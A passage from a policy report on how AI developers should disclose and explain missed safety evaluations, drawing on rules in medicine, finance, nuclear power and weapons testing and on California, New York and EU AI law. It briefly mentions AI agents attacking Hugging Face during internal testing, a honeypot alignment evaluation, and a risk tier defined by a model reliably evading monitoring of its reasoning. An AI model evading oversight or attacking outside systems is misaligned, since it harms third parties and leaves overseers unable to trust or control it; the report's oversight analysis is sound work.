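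The weakness is that a developer can write such a notice falsely. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 missed evaluations, secrecy rules prevented 200 developers from explaining their harmless reasons. Suppose these developers now publish a notice naming only the ground for secrecy, and 90 developers with bad reasons falsely do the same. The chance that a developer who publishes such a notice has a bad reason is then 90 out of 290, or 31%. If the prospect of an outside check deterred 60 of the 90, the chance would fall to 30 out of 230, or 13%.

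The developer should state in the notice who is asserting that the reason must stay confidential. "Confidential for security reasons" could come from a government, a lawyer or a marketing department. A developer that falsely attributes its silence to a government risks having the government deny it.

In rare cases, a law may forbid the developer even to admit that it dropped or delayed an evaluation. The developer can then publish a complete, dated list of the evaluations it did carry out, and leave readers to notice which announced ones are missing. This works only if it publishes the same kind of list for every model.

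### A full reason to a regulator or auditor

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors and companies publish summarised or redacted reports and share the full versions with the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators. A few members of the audit team could examine especially sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and to the security firms they hire to attack their networks.

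Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and they can rule out significant deception only at the highest. Brundage and colleagues regard the top two levels as not yet feasible for AI. But checking why a company missed a test is much easier than checking whether a model is safe. An auditor would mostly need the contract with the evaluator, a few emails, the minutes of the release meeting and an hour with the person who made the decision. The auditor could then publish a single sentence confirming that the company's stated reason for withholding information was genuine and applied to what it had withheld.

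Choosing who should receive the full explanation is harder. AISI can keep secrets, but it is not a regulator, and it was the party that didn't get the models in the September dispute. CAISI would be a natural choice for an American company, but its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to Head Topics. An office that answers to the White House can't independently judge whether a White House request for silence was justified. A congressional committee with access to classified information would be better placed to do so. For trade secrets or contracts, a private auditor would be enough, as long as the company discloses what it pays the auditor.

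Developers should still publish a notice when they give a regulator a confidential account, because a bank deciding whether to give Mythos 5.1 access to its network cannot see the confidential account.

### Publication after a fixed delay

Most reasons for secrecy about a missed test are temporary. They no longer apply once the developer fixes a flaw, launches the product or finishes its work with the evaluator. Security researchers have long handled software flaws on this basis. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for them, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details.

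The same period would suit a reason that might help attackers. A developer should withhold a trade secret about an unreleased product only until the product's launch, and a contractual restriction should last only until the evaluator has reported or confirmed that it won't. A government's request is the exception because some secrets last for years, but the developer can still set a date on which it will ask again. The government would then have to renew its request deliberately. The instruction to CAISI to publish nothing while the government carried out an executive order had no such date.

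If Anthropic had adopted a 90-day limit on 1 September, its explanation would have been due on 30 November. By then it had released a newer model, Opus 5.5, and most customers had probably decided whether to use Mythos 5.1, so the explanation would have been of little use to them. A delayed explanation is more useful to AISI, which has to decide how many staff to keep ready for Anthropic's next model, and to legislators deciding whether AISI needs legal powers. Managers releasing a model also have less to gain from inventing a security reason to hide an ordinary one if they know the real reason will come out in three months.

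## How medicine, finance, nuclear power and weapons testing handle missed tests

Medicine, finance, nuclear power and weapons testing all have rules for missed tests or reports. Researchers who stop a clinical trial early have to give the reason on a public American website, and a company listed in the United States that can't file its accounts on time has one business day to explain why. Nuclear plant operators who find they have skipped a safety check can, under certain conditions, take extra time to run it. The Pentagon may skip firing live ammunition at a new armoured vehicle only if it tells Congress how it will test the vehicle instead.

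Nobody wrote these rules with AI models in mind, and several of them work badly, but they have produced decades of explanations for missed tests that can be studied. The rules tend to work best where someone outside the organisation already knows that a test is due and can act on a poor explanation.

### Clinical trials that stop early

Researchers register their trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs, and list the outcomes they plan to measure and the dates they expect to start and finish. If they suspend a trial or end it early, they have to fill in a field called "Why Study Stopped", which allows 250 characters, or about two sentences.

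The field was introduced in February 2007 as an optional entry of up to 160 characters, according to *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*. The register's *Protocol Definitions* now make it compulsory for studies that started on or after 18 January 2017. Researchers need to give only the cause, one of the six things a published reason should contain.

Even so, the entries are informative. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used a language model to sort the reasons for 28,561 stopped trials. The most common reason, at 37%, was failing to enrol enough patients. Just under 8% stopped for "negative" reasons, such as doubts that the treatment worked, and a little over 3% stopped because of safety or side effects.

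The reasons sponsors give vary between the phases of research much as truthful ones should. Sponsors cited safety problems relatively more often in phase I, when researchers first give a drug to people, and negative results relatively more often in phases II and III, when researchers look for a benefit. Some sponsors with bad data probably do blame recruitment, but this pattern would be unlikely if sponsors mostly invented their reasons.

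Empty explanations were also fairly rare in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, which covered 367 terminated trials at German and Californian university medical centres. Two thirds had stopped for reasons unconnected with the science, mainly slow recruitment, and 22% for scientific reasons. The researchers running the trials gave no reason for 10% and a reason too vague to classify for another 3%. The vague entries included "Protocol modification" and "Core study 12011.201 was terminated", which doesn't explain why the core study ended.

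Two studies of single specialties seem to show a much worse record. In *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials*, 53 of 112 discontinued trials had no reason on the register. In *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials*, the figure was 33 of 57, but 29 of those 57 trials had an "unknown" status. The register assigns that status when researchers stop updating an entry, and the field for reasons applies only to trials that someone has declared stopped. If all 24 stated reasons came from the other 28 trials, researchers explained 86% of the trials they declared stopped.

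The larger gap is therefore the trials that nobody declares stopped. Some of this may be neglect, but *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left completed trials marked as ongoing to avoid disclosing the results. Asking for reasons afterwards achieves little, as the neuro-oncology team found when it emailed the researchers behind 24 unexplained trials and got a reason from two.

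An AI developer could avoid explaining a dropped test in the same way, by never admitting that it had dropped it. A rule that only requires developers to explain cancellations would miss these cases. A better rule would require a status for every announced evaluation on a fixed date and count any entry that hasn't been updated as a missed test.

### Results that arrive late

Sponsors have a separate duty to post a summary of a trial's results within about a year of its primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data for the main outcome. This duty applies to most trials beyond phase I that involve a drug or device regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and have a link to the United States, as Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) explains.

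Sponsors can get more time to report results in two ways. If the FDA has not yet approved the product, or the sponsor is seeking approval for a new use, the sponsor can file a certificate and generally wait up to two more years. In other cases, it can ask the National Institutes of Health for an extension, but has to give its reasons and a new date. In both cases the sponsor has to act before the results are due.

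The penalties are heavy and include fines, the loss of federal grants and prosecution, but the FDA has rarely enforced the rule. On 30 March 2026 it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, but these were only reminders (National Law Review, *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*, 2026). TranspariMED (2026), a campaign group, thought this was the first time most of the institutions had heard from the agency about their duty to report results. The agency's own analysis found that 29.6% of the trials that very probably fell under the rule had no results on the register (FDA, 2026). In October, the agency sent formal letters of noncompliance to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, 2026).

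The rule seems to work somewhat even though the government has hardly enforced it. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on the register for 46% of 1,091 trials, compared with 77% for trials under the federal mandates. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how many staff their sponsors have for paperwork, so the mandates may not explain the whole 31-percentage-point gap.

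Outsiders provide some of the pressure that regulators don't. The FDA doesn't publicly track compliance, so the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science does. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* ranks sponsors and counts how many days overdue each trial is. A small academic team can do this only because the register contains a completion date for every trial. Building an equivalent for AI evaluations today would require collecting the announcements from frameworks, pledges and interviews, and then arguing about when most of the evaluations were due.

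### Outcomes that researchers change without saying so

Researchers can also publish a trial on time but leave out outcomes they had planned to measure. For their COMPare project in late 2015, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford compared all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks with the trials' registered plans or protocols. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without declaring them as new.

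This resembles a developer that announces one hacking test and reports another. The results may be accurate, but researchers who choose outcomes after seeing the data can nearly always find a favorable one.

Goldacre's team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Some journals published none of the letters they received, and one published all of them. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomised trials under which authors were already supposed to declare and explain changes to their outcomes. Under the 2025 edition, authors should report any outcomes or analyses that were not in the original plan and explain why they were added.

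The new wording is good, and the STREAM checklist for AI model reports could borrow it. But COMPare suggests that wording was not the main obstacle. Editors had the standard, the registered plan and a letter identifying the discrepancy, yet they left more than half of the letters unpublished. Some editors misunderstood what CONSORT required, and a journal that has just published a paper has little to gain from showing that it missed something. An AI developer that checks its own system card against its announcements has at least as strong an incentive to overlook a gap.

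### Drug studies that come after approval

The FDA often approves a drug on condition that the company studies it further once patients are taking it. This is probably the closest parallel to an AI developer that releases a model with tests outstanding, because in both cases customers use the product before those studies or tests are finished.

The company has to report the study's progress to the FDA each year or explain why it failed to carry the study out. For drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on preliminary evidence of benefit, these reports are due every 180 days. The U.S. Code makes the reasons for a failure public information. The agency publishes a list of the studies and updates it every three months, with a short explanation for each delayed or terminated study.

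FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* describes two details of the list that would be easy to copy. If the company gave no explanation, the entry reads, "An explanation of status was not provided in the annual status report," so readers can see that it is missing without comparing documents. The agency also judges delay against the original schedule, so a company can't lose the "delayed" label by agreeing to a new date, though it can by getting back on schedule in the next phase.

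If a company misses its deadline for a study, the FDA must publish a statement that the study is incomplete and, if it found the company's reasons unsatisfactory, say so. For drugs with accelerated approval, the agency may also require the company to tell prescribing doctors which questions about the drug's benefits and safety remain unanswered, according to the legal website FindLaw's copy of the statute. An AI developer's customers would find such a message more useful than the cause of the delay.

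None of this ensures that companies finish the studies. KFF Health News' *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* analysed the list in August 2026 and found almost 600 delayed studies of nearly 350 products. About a third of ongoing studies were behind schedule. Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, won approval in 2021 although FDA experts had objected that the safety data were limited. By last autumn its required safety study had enrolled 21 of a planned 300 patients. The agency has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused, which was one of the risks the study was supposed to assess.

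The explanations also vary in quality. For an overdue study of the covid treatment Paxlovid in pregnant women, the explanation in the database was that "the trial completion and final report milestones were missed", with no reason given.

A government spokesperson told KFF Health News that delays can have legitimate causes and that nobody should take one as evidence of an unresolved safety problem. That is generally fair, since a study of a rare disease may run out of patients. But without an explanation, a doctor can't distinguish such a study from one that the company has neglected. Companies can neglect a study and still sell the drug in the meantime. Government auditors estimated that Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on accelerated-approval drugs whose confirmatory trials were past their planned completion dates.

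RAPS's *Study*, a report by an association of regulatory professionals, gives a more favourable figure. It describes research in *JAMA Network Open* that found completed post-approval studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had such requirements or commitments from the time of approval. This is compatible with the KFF Health News figure, which counted studies that were late at one moment, because many late studies eventually finish. The FDA also removes a study from its list within a year of accepting it, so slow studies stay on the list much longer than prompt ones. The record therefore shows frequent delay more than abandonment. But an AI developer may replace a model within months, so a late study of that model could be no more useful than no study.

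### Late accounts

American securities law imposes the strictest of these duties to explain. Under Rule 12b-25, a listed company that can't file its annual or quarterly report on time must file a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) no later than one business day after the due date, giving the reasons "in reasonable detail" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014, wording still in force). The notice is public, and the SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) says it is meant to inform both the regulator and "the marketplace".

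The company must also disclose whether it expects its results to differ significantly from those of the same period a year earlier. If so, it must describe and quantify the change, or explain why it can't quantify it, according to Mondaq's *Recent SEC Enforcement Activity Serves as a Reminder*. Companies therefore can't lawfully use a delay to hide bad news. Under an equivalent rule, an AI developer reporting that a hacking test was late would also have to disclose if the early results were much worse than the previous model's.

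If the company blames someone else for the delay, it must disclose that as well and attach a signed statement from that person or firm. Securities Lawyer 101's *Form 12b-25 Extension* notes that the party blamed is typically the auditor. The signed statement requirement makes it risky to blame an auditor who was ready on time. AI developers could easily attach a similar statement when they attribute a missed test to an outside evaluator.

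A company that explains why its report will be late gets 15 more calendar days to file an annual report, or five for a quarterly one, if it couldn't have filed on time without unreasonable effort or expense. A report filed within the extension counts as on time. A company that misses the extended deadline can lose for twelve months the use of Form S-3, a quick way to register new shares for sale, according to PLI, a provider of legal training. AI developers currently get no such benefit for publishing their reasons, which may partly explain why so few do.

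The SEC has punished companies for giving incomplete reasons as well as for giving none. In August 2023 it announced five cases against companies that had not disclosed in their late-filing notices that they were late because they expected to correct earlier accounts. It had brought eight similar cases in 2021. The fines were only tens of thousands of dollars each, so the publicity probably hurt more. The cases were easy to prove because the companies announced the corrections themselves soon afterwards. Comparing an organisation's stated reason with its later disclosures is an easy way to catch a misleading explanation, and outsiders could do the same with AI developers.

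Accounting researchers, among them Eli Bartov and Yaniv Konchitchki, have generally found that share prices fall when a company announces that it will file late, and fall further when it blames accounting problems than when it gives a routine-sounding reason. This roughly fits the economic theory in which buyers discount a seller according to what it discloses. It also means that a company with accounting problems is tempted to give another reason to limit the fall in its share price, and the SEC has had to punish companies for doing so.

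The share-price evidence doesn't transfer easily to AI. Investors who misjudge a late notice lose money, and professional analysts work to avoid such mistakes. But most of the leading AI developers have had no publicly traded shares.

### Comply or explain in British boardrooms

Britain gives companies more freedom. Since the Cadbury report on corporate governance in 1992, companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market have had to state each year whether they followed a code of good practice and explain any departures. The code covers matters such as how many directors should be independent of management. Companies may depart from it because a different arrangement may suit them better. They give their explanation in the annual report, and shareholders decide whether it is convincing.

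Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004. They found that compliance with the code rose, but companies that departed from it frequently gave standard explanations that revealed little about their circumstances. Shareholders were supposed to object to such explanations, but few have much reason to study a governance statement if the company is making money.

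Arcot and Bruno also found that companies with genuine, well-explained reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest, including those that complied with everything. This doesn't prove that explaining improves performance, because well-run companies may write better explanations. But a shareholder who treated every departure as a failing would have misjudged some of the best-performing companies in the sample. Critics who only count missed tests could similarly misjudge an AI developer that replaces a weak test with a stronger one and describes the change properly.

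The Financial Reporting Council, which writes the code, published guidance on better explanations in 2021. It asked companies to describe the background, give a convincing rationale, discuss any risks and how they would reduce them, and say when they intended to comply. These points are close to the minimum an AI developer should publish about a missed evaluation, but they leave out who made the decision. The council still needed to publish this guidance almost thirty years after Cadbury, which suggests that a duty to explain does not produce good explanations by itself. The SEC's rule has had better results on what matters most, probably because a regulator can fine a company for leaving out the real cause.

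### A missed safety check at a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant's licence lists safety checks, called surveillances, and how often the operators must run each one. It also sets limiting conditions for operation, which are the minimum working equipment the plant needs to run normally. Surveillance requirement 3.0.3 applies when operators discover that they have missed a check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes the standard wording.

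Suppose operators at a nuclear plant are supposed to test a pump every 92 days. A separate rule lets them stretch the interval by a quarter, to 115 days. On day 120, they discover that they forgot the test. They don't have to treat the pump as broken immediately, because the rule for missed tests gives them 24 hours or the length of the normal interval, whichever is greater, to run it. Here that means up to another 92 days. If they take longer than 24 hours, they have to evaluate and manage the risk of waiting. The NRC specifies that if the delay period ends without a test, they must immediately declare that the plant doesn't meet its limiting condition. They then have to take the actions the licence prescribes for a failed pump, which can end in shutting down the reactor.

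The grace period used to be much shorter. In 1987 the NRC concluded that 24 hours was an acceptable limit, after considering the condition of the plant, the available staff, the time a check takes and the safety significance of the delay. Before that, a forgotten check could force an unnecessary shutdown, even though equipment usually passes a late check.

The industry later proposed the present arrangement in the Technical Specification Task Force's *Missed Surveillance Requirements*, and the NRC invited comments in its *Notice of Opportunity To Comment on Model Safety Evaluation* (2001). According to an NRC letter, the amendment to the licence of the Braidwood plant in Illinois changed "whichever is less" to "whichever is greater" and added the risk evaluation. The grace period for a missed quarterly check thus rose from one day to about three months, in exchange for an analysis that may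 be purely qualitative. These terms are generous to the industry, but they prevent operators from rushing a delicate test to meet a deadline.

The public learns fairly little about why a nuclear plant ran a check late. The operators record the cause in the plant's own files, which NRC inspectors can read. Under the NRC's event-reporting rules, the plant needn't file a public report if the operators have since run the check and the equipment worked. If the equipment turns out to have been unable to do its job for longer than the licence allows, the plant generally has to publish a report, including the cause, within 60 days.

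This gives only limited support to AI developers that would prefer to say nothing about a late test if the model passes. A late pass does show that an unchanged model would have passed at release, much as a pump that works today probably worked last week. But experts often disagree about what an AI evaluation has shown, whereas a pump test has a clear pass mark. The nuclear regulator also has inspectors on site. Under the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), they examine at least 30 to 35 tests a year at most sites, with roughly 180 to 210 hours set aside for the work. They see only a sample, so they may not catch every missed check. But because someone outside the company can compare the schedule with the records, the public can more reasonably do without a notice.

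The most useful part of the rule is that operators who have no test result by the end of the delay period must act as though the equipment had failed. OpenAI has sometimes similarly treated a model as though it had crossed a danger threshold when the company couldn't rule that out. Developers could make this their policy for any missing test.

### Skipping live-fire tests

The US Army's experience with its Bradley Fighting Vehicle in the 1980s convinced many people that the army had not adequately considered or tested whether equipment and crews would survive an attack. Congress responded with a law requiring live-fire tests, according to the National Academies. The Pentagon may build only a limited first batch of a major new vehicle or weapon platform until it has fired realistic munitions at one loaded with fuel and ammunition and reported the results to Congress. The tests must also happen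 early enough for engineers to fix any design weakness.

The Secretary of Defense can waive the full test only by certifying to Congress that it would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical", according to the U.S. Code, so expense alone isn't enough. The certificate is normally due before the system enters full development, long before anyone could know the test's result. This is an important difference from AI, where a developer can drop an evaluation after seeing the first results. For programmes that start at a later stage, Congress allows certification as soon as practicable afterwards.

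The Secretary must also send a report that explains how the department will assess the system without the full test and considers the alternatives, which may include firing at individual components, computer simulation and data from real combat. The Pentagon's testing office, which is separate from the programmes that buy weapons, has to approve the alternative plan, according to AcqNotes' *Live Fire Test and Evaluation Waiver*. An AI developer that followed this model would have to describe its substitute test before skipping the original.

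The Pentagon sought such a waiver for the F-22 fighter, and the National Academies studied the request. The case for it was plausible because each aircraft was extremely expensive and the F-22's requirements put more emphasis on avoiding hits than on surviving them. Outside experts can offer a useful opinion on that sort of trade-off if they hear about it in time.

It is harder to judge how well the procedure works overall. The law sets no fine for a bad waiver, but a programme can't lawfully enter full production without a test or a valid waiver, and Congress controls the money. However, the department certifies its own difficulties with testing, and it must send its reasons to Congress but doesn't have to publish them. In wartime, the President may suspend any of these provisions.

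### What AI testing lacks

| Regime | When the reason is due | Who gets it | Main penalty | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped clinical trials | When researchers update the register | The public | Fines, rarely used | Mostly informative, but some trials never declared stopped |
| Late trial results | Before the results are due, if seeking more time | The National Institutes of Health | Fines and loss of grants, rarely used | About 70% to 77% of covered trials have results posted |
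| Changed trial outcomes | On publication | Editors and readers | A published correction, at most | Poor in COMPare |
| Post-approval drug studies | Every year, or every 180 days | The FDA and the public | Public criticism, fines | About a third of ongoing studies delayed |
| Late company accounts | One business day after the deadline | The SEC and the public | Fines, loss of quick share sales | Strong, with some misleading reasons |
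| British governance code | In the annual report | Shareholders | Shareholders' disapproval | Many empty explanations |
| Nuclear safety checks | Risk evaluation if the delay exceeds 24 hours | Plant records and inspectors | Treating the equipment as failed | Strict consequence, little public information |
| Live-fire tests | Normally before full development | Congress | No full production | Requires a substitute test, but the Pentagon certifies its own case |

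AI developers have no common register of planned evaluations, apart from whatever the new AI laws require. Medicine has one, and its flaws are mostly entries that researchers fail to update. Medical journals, as well as the law, pushed researchers to register their trials. Registrations rose sharply in 2005, when leading journals began refusing to publish trials that hadn't been registered before they started. Large customers and outside evaluators could put similar pressure on AI developers by declining to work with those that don't list their planned tests.

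AI developers also rarely face a fixed deadline. Annual financial reports have a set due date, and a plant operator can calculate when a check is due from the date of the last one. Google and its critics had no such date for the report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The natural deadline for an AI evaluation is the model's release. A developer that wants more time could name a later date beforehand, as sponsors of clinical trials must.

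The third thing missing is a body that checks explanations. The SEC can fine a company for an incomplete explanation, the FDA can declare one unsatisfactory, and nuclear inspectors can ask to see the records. AISI has no comparable power. Journal editors had both a standard and the evidence but often did nothing, so giving somebody the task isn't enough. The checker needs to be independent of the organisation it checks and to face consequences if it ignores a complaint.

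The register probably has to come first of the three, because without it an inspector would have to take the developer's word for what it had planned.

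## What AI laws and codes require

Laws in California and Europe require the largest AI developers to report on their safety tests, and a New York law will do the same from 1 January 2027. None clearly requires a developer to tell the public why an announced test didn't happen. The table summarizes the rules already in force.

| Rules | Must a developer list its planned evaluations? | Must it disclose a missed one? | Must it publish the reason? |
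|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, only its general approach | Not directly, but it must report how far outsiders were involved | No |
| EU code of practice | Partly, in a framework that goes to a regulator | To the regulator, if no outside evaluator tested the model | No |
| Laws against deception | No | Only if silence would make its other statements misleading | No |

### A missed test under SB 53

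California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the most computing-intensive models and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

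The company must describe its approach to ten subjects, including its use of outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to name a test, an evaluator or a date. If it promises a particular test, it must run that test.

The act is more exact about timing. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under this rule, Google and its critics would have had less to dispute in 2025. They might still have disagreed about the word "deploy", because the act exempts giving a model to others mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it, but that exemption would be hard to apply to Google's "experimental" release.

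In the report, the company must summarise the risk assessments it "conducted" under its framework, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, but runs only the first two tests. It could summarise both accurately without mentioning the third. Someone who compared the report with the framework would notice the gap, but the company wouldn't have to point it out. If no outsider tested the model, the company must disclose that, but it doesn't have to disclose that it had planned outside testing.

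Skipping the third test would itself violate the duty to comply with the framework, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Lawmakers reduced this maximum from $10 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Even for the smallest company under this duty, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

The penalty could still discourage candour, because a notice admitting a missed test would be evidence against the company. A British company that departs from the corporate governance code can meet its obligations by explaining why. SB 53 has no such option, so a developer whose lawyer advises silence will probably not disclose a skipped test, even if it had a good reason for skipping it.

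The act does, however, prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they followed their framework. If the company in the example wrote that it had completed all the assessments in its framework, it would violate this rule as well. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which might protect a company whose safety team had been told, wrongly but credibly, that another team had run the test.

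In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53. The amendments quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to better protect their internal systems. They would not require developers to disclose missed tests.

### What California lets developers keep confidential

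SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The published description resembles a notice that gives only the ground for secrecy, and an investigator could later check the full text.

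But the act does more to control redactions than omissions. If a developer's draft report explained why an outside hacking test had stopped, and the developer blacked out the details, it would have to justify doing so. If it deleted the explanation before publication, or never wrote one, it could argue that it had redacted nothing.

Tests of models that a company uses only internally are even less visible. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but the final act keeps even the summaries confidential, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Only the state could, in principle, notice a missing summary, even though internal testing can affect outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents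 attacked Hugging Face.

SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation if they report a violation, but lawmakers removed contractors from these protections before passing the bill. Outside evaluators often work under contract, so the act may not protect some of the people best placed to report a missed evaluation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally differed a good deal from SB 53, but the governor and legislature agreed on a final version that follows California's law closely. The two laws treat missed tests in much the same way. Under the RAISE Act, developers must publish a framework, comply with it and report on new models, but the act doesn't separately require them to explain why a test didn't take place.

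Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for repeated ones. New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and write rules under the act. That office would be a natural place to try out a status list of announced evaluations, since the department already supervises banks and insurers that report to it on fixed dates.

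Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to have independent audits from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. An auditor who can read internal plans could discover that a company had dropped a test without announcing the change, which no reader of a system card can do. The public would benefit only if the auditor published specific findings. A statement that a company "substantially complied" with its framework could omit a missed test as easily as the company's own report could.

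### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market. Companies can show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the act's requirements apply whether or not a company signs. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

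Signatories must write a framework that describes the risk assessments they carry out and those they plan. In it, they must identify and justify the points in a model's development at which they will run lighter evaluations between the full ones. This is closer to a schedule than anything SB 53 requires, but the framework needn't list named tests.

Before selling a model in Europe, a signatory to the code must give a detailed report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report may be up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim report that includes its justification for releasing the model. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after the release, before the code existed. Even if that short card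 had counted as a full report, it would have missed the extended deadline by one day.

The code also requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A signatory that relies on either exception must justify this in its report to the AI Office. If it couldn't find an evaluator, it must also allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

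This rule comes closer than any other in these instruments to requiring a reason for a missed evaluation. A company has to show that one of two specific conditions was met, so it can't just write that its testing "continues to evolve". However, the rule covers only outside evaluations, and the company gives its justification to the AI Office in confidence.

The public gets much less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. The summary of a report must describe the results in general terms, but the code doesn't require it to include the justification for having no outside evaluator. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of its framework under the code, so it may leave out material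 that the AI Office receives.

A company's published policy can also state a firm duty loosely, as OpenAI's does. The code requires outside evaluation except in the two situations described. OpenAI writes in its framework that it "may" seek input from outside experts, and that this "may" include independent evaluators. The code still binds OpenAI as a signatory, but someone who read only the framework wouldn't know that a release without outside testing needs a justification.

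### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. Its new allegations concerned the releases of a GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, covers four categories of risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any of these categories for any of the three releases, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

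A tier is a level from 1 to 3 that describes what a model can do. In the hacking category, a Tier 1 model may help with known methods of attack, while a Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each of the four categories.

OpenAI writes in its framework that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for those related to AI systems improving themselves.

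Other passages make it harder for OpenAI to treat the tiers as optional. OpenAI writes that it reviews each category's tiers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also promises that models will undergo automated evaluations before deployment, designed to indicate whether they have reached a new tier. So it was reasonable to expect OpenAI to place Astra in a tier for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, and at least to try to do so for loss of control.

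OpenAI doesn't expressly promise in its framework to publish the tiers. It undertakes to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches, but doesn't mention tiers in that sentence. It also says that it records the results of its assessments in a report, which it identifies as the transparency report under SB 53. The act requires that report to be public and to summarise the results. If OpenAI assigned a tier, the tier would probably count as a result, so SB 53 may require OpenAI to publish it.

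OpenAI did publish ratings, but under its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in that family High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement. Astra received the highest hacking rating, Critical. Readers lose little from the missing tiers in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, because they can roughly convert some of the ratings. OpenAI describes Tier 3 for hacking in almost the same words as Critical, and Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons in almost the same words as High.

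Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, as the Midas Project points out. But Forlini goes too far in stating that no section of the system cards corresponds to any of the four categories. The newer framework includes self-improvement under loss of control, and OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has a section on alignment, with a "honeypot" evaluation that gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave. On 9 September, OpenAI added to that section that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

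OpenAI thus ran at least some of the relevant tests on Astra but didn't publish a conclusion about which tier the results supported. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. Without that conclusion, customers can't tell whether OpenAI regarded the monitoring problems it had disclosed in Astra as reliable evasion, which would place the model in Tier 2, or as something less serious.

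OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. This is a fair account of how the two documents relate, but it doesn't address the accusation. OpenAI states in the Frontier Governance Framework that this newer document, not the Preparedness Framework, is its framework under California's law. OpenAI also didn't say in the quoted reply whether it had assigned any tiers.

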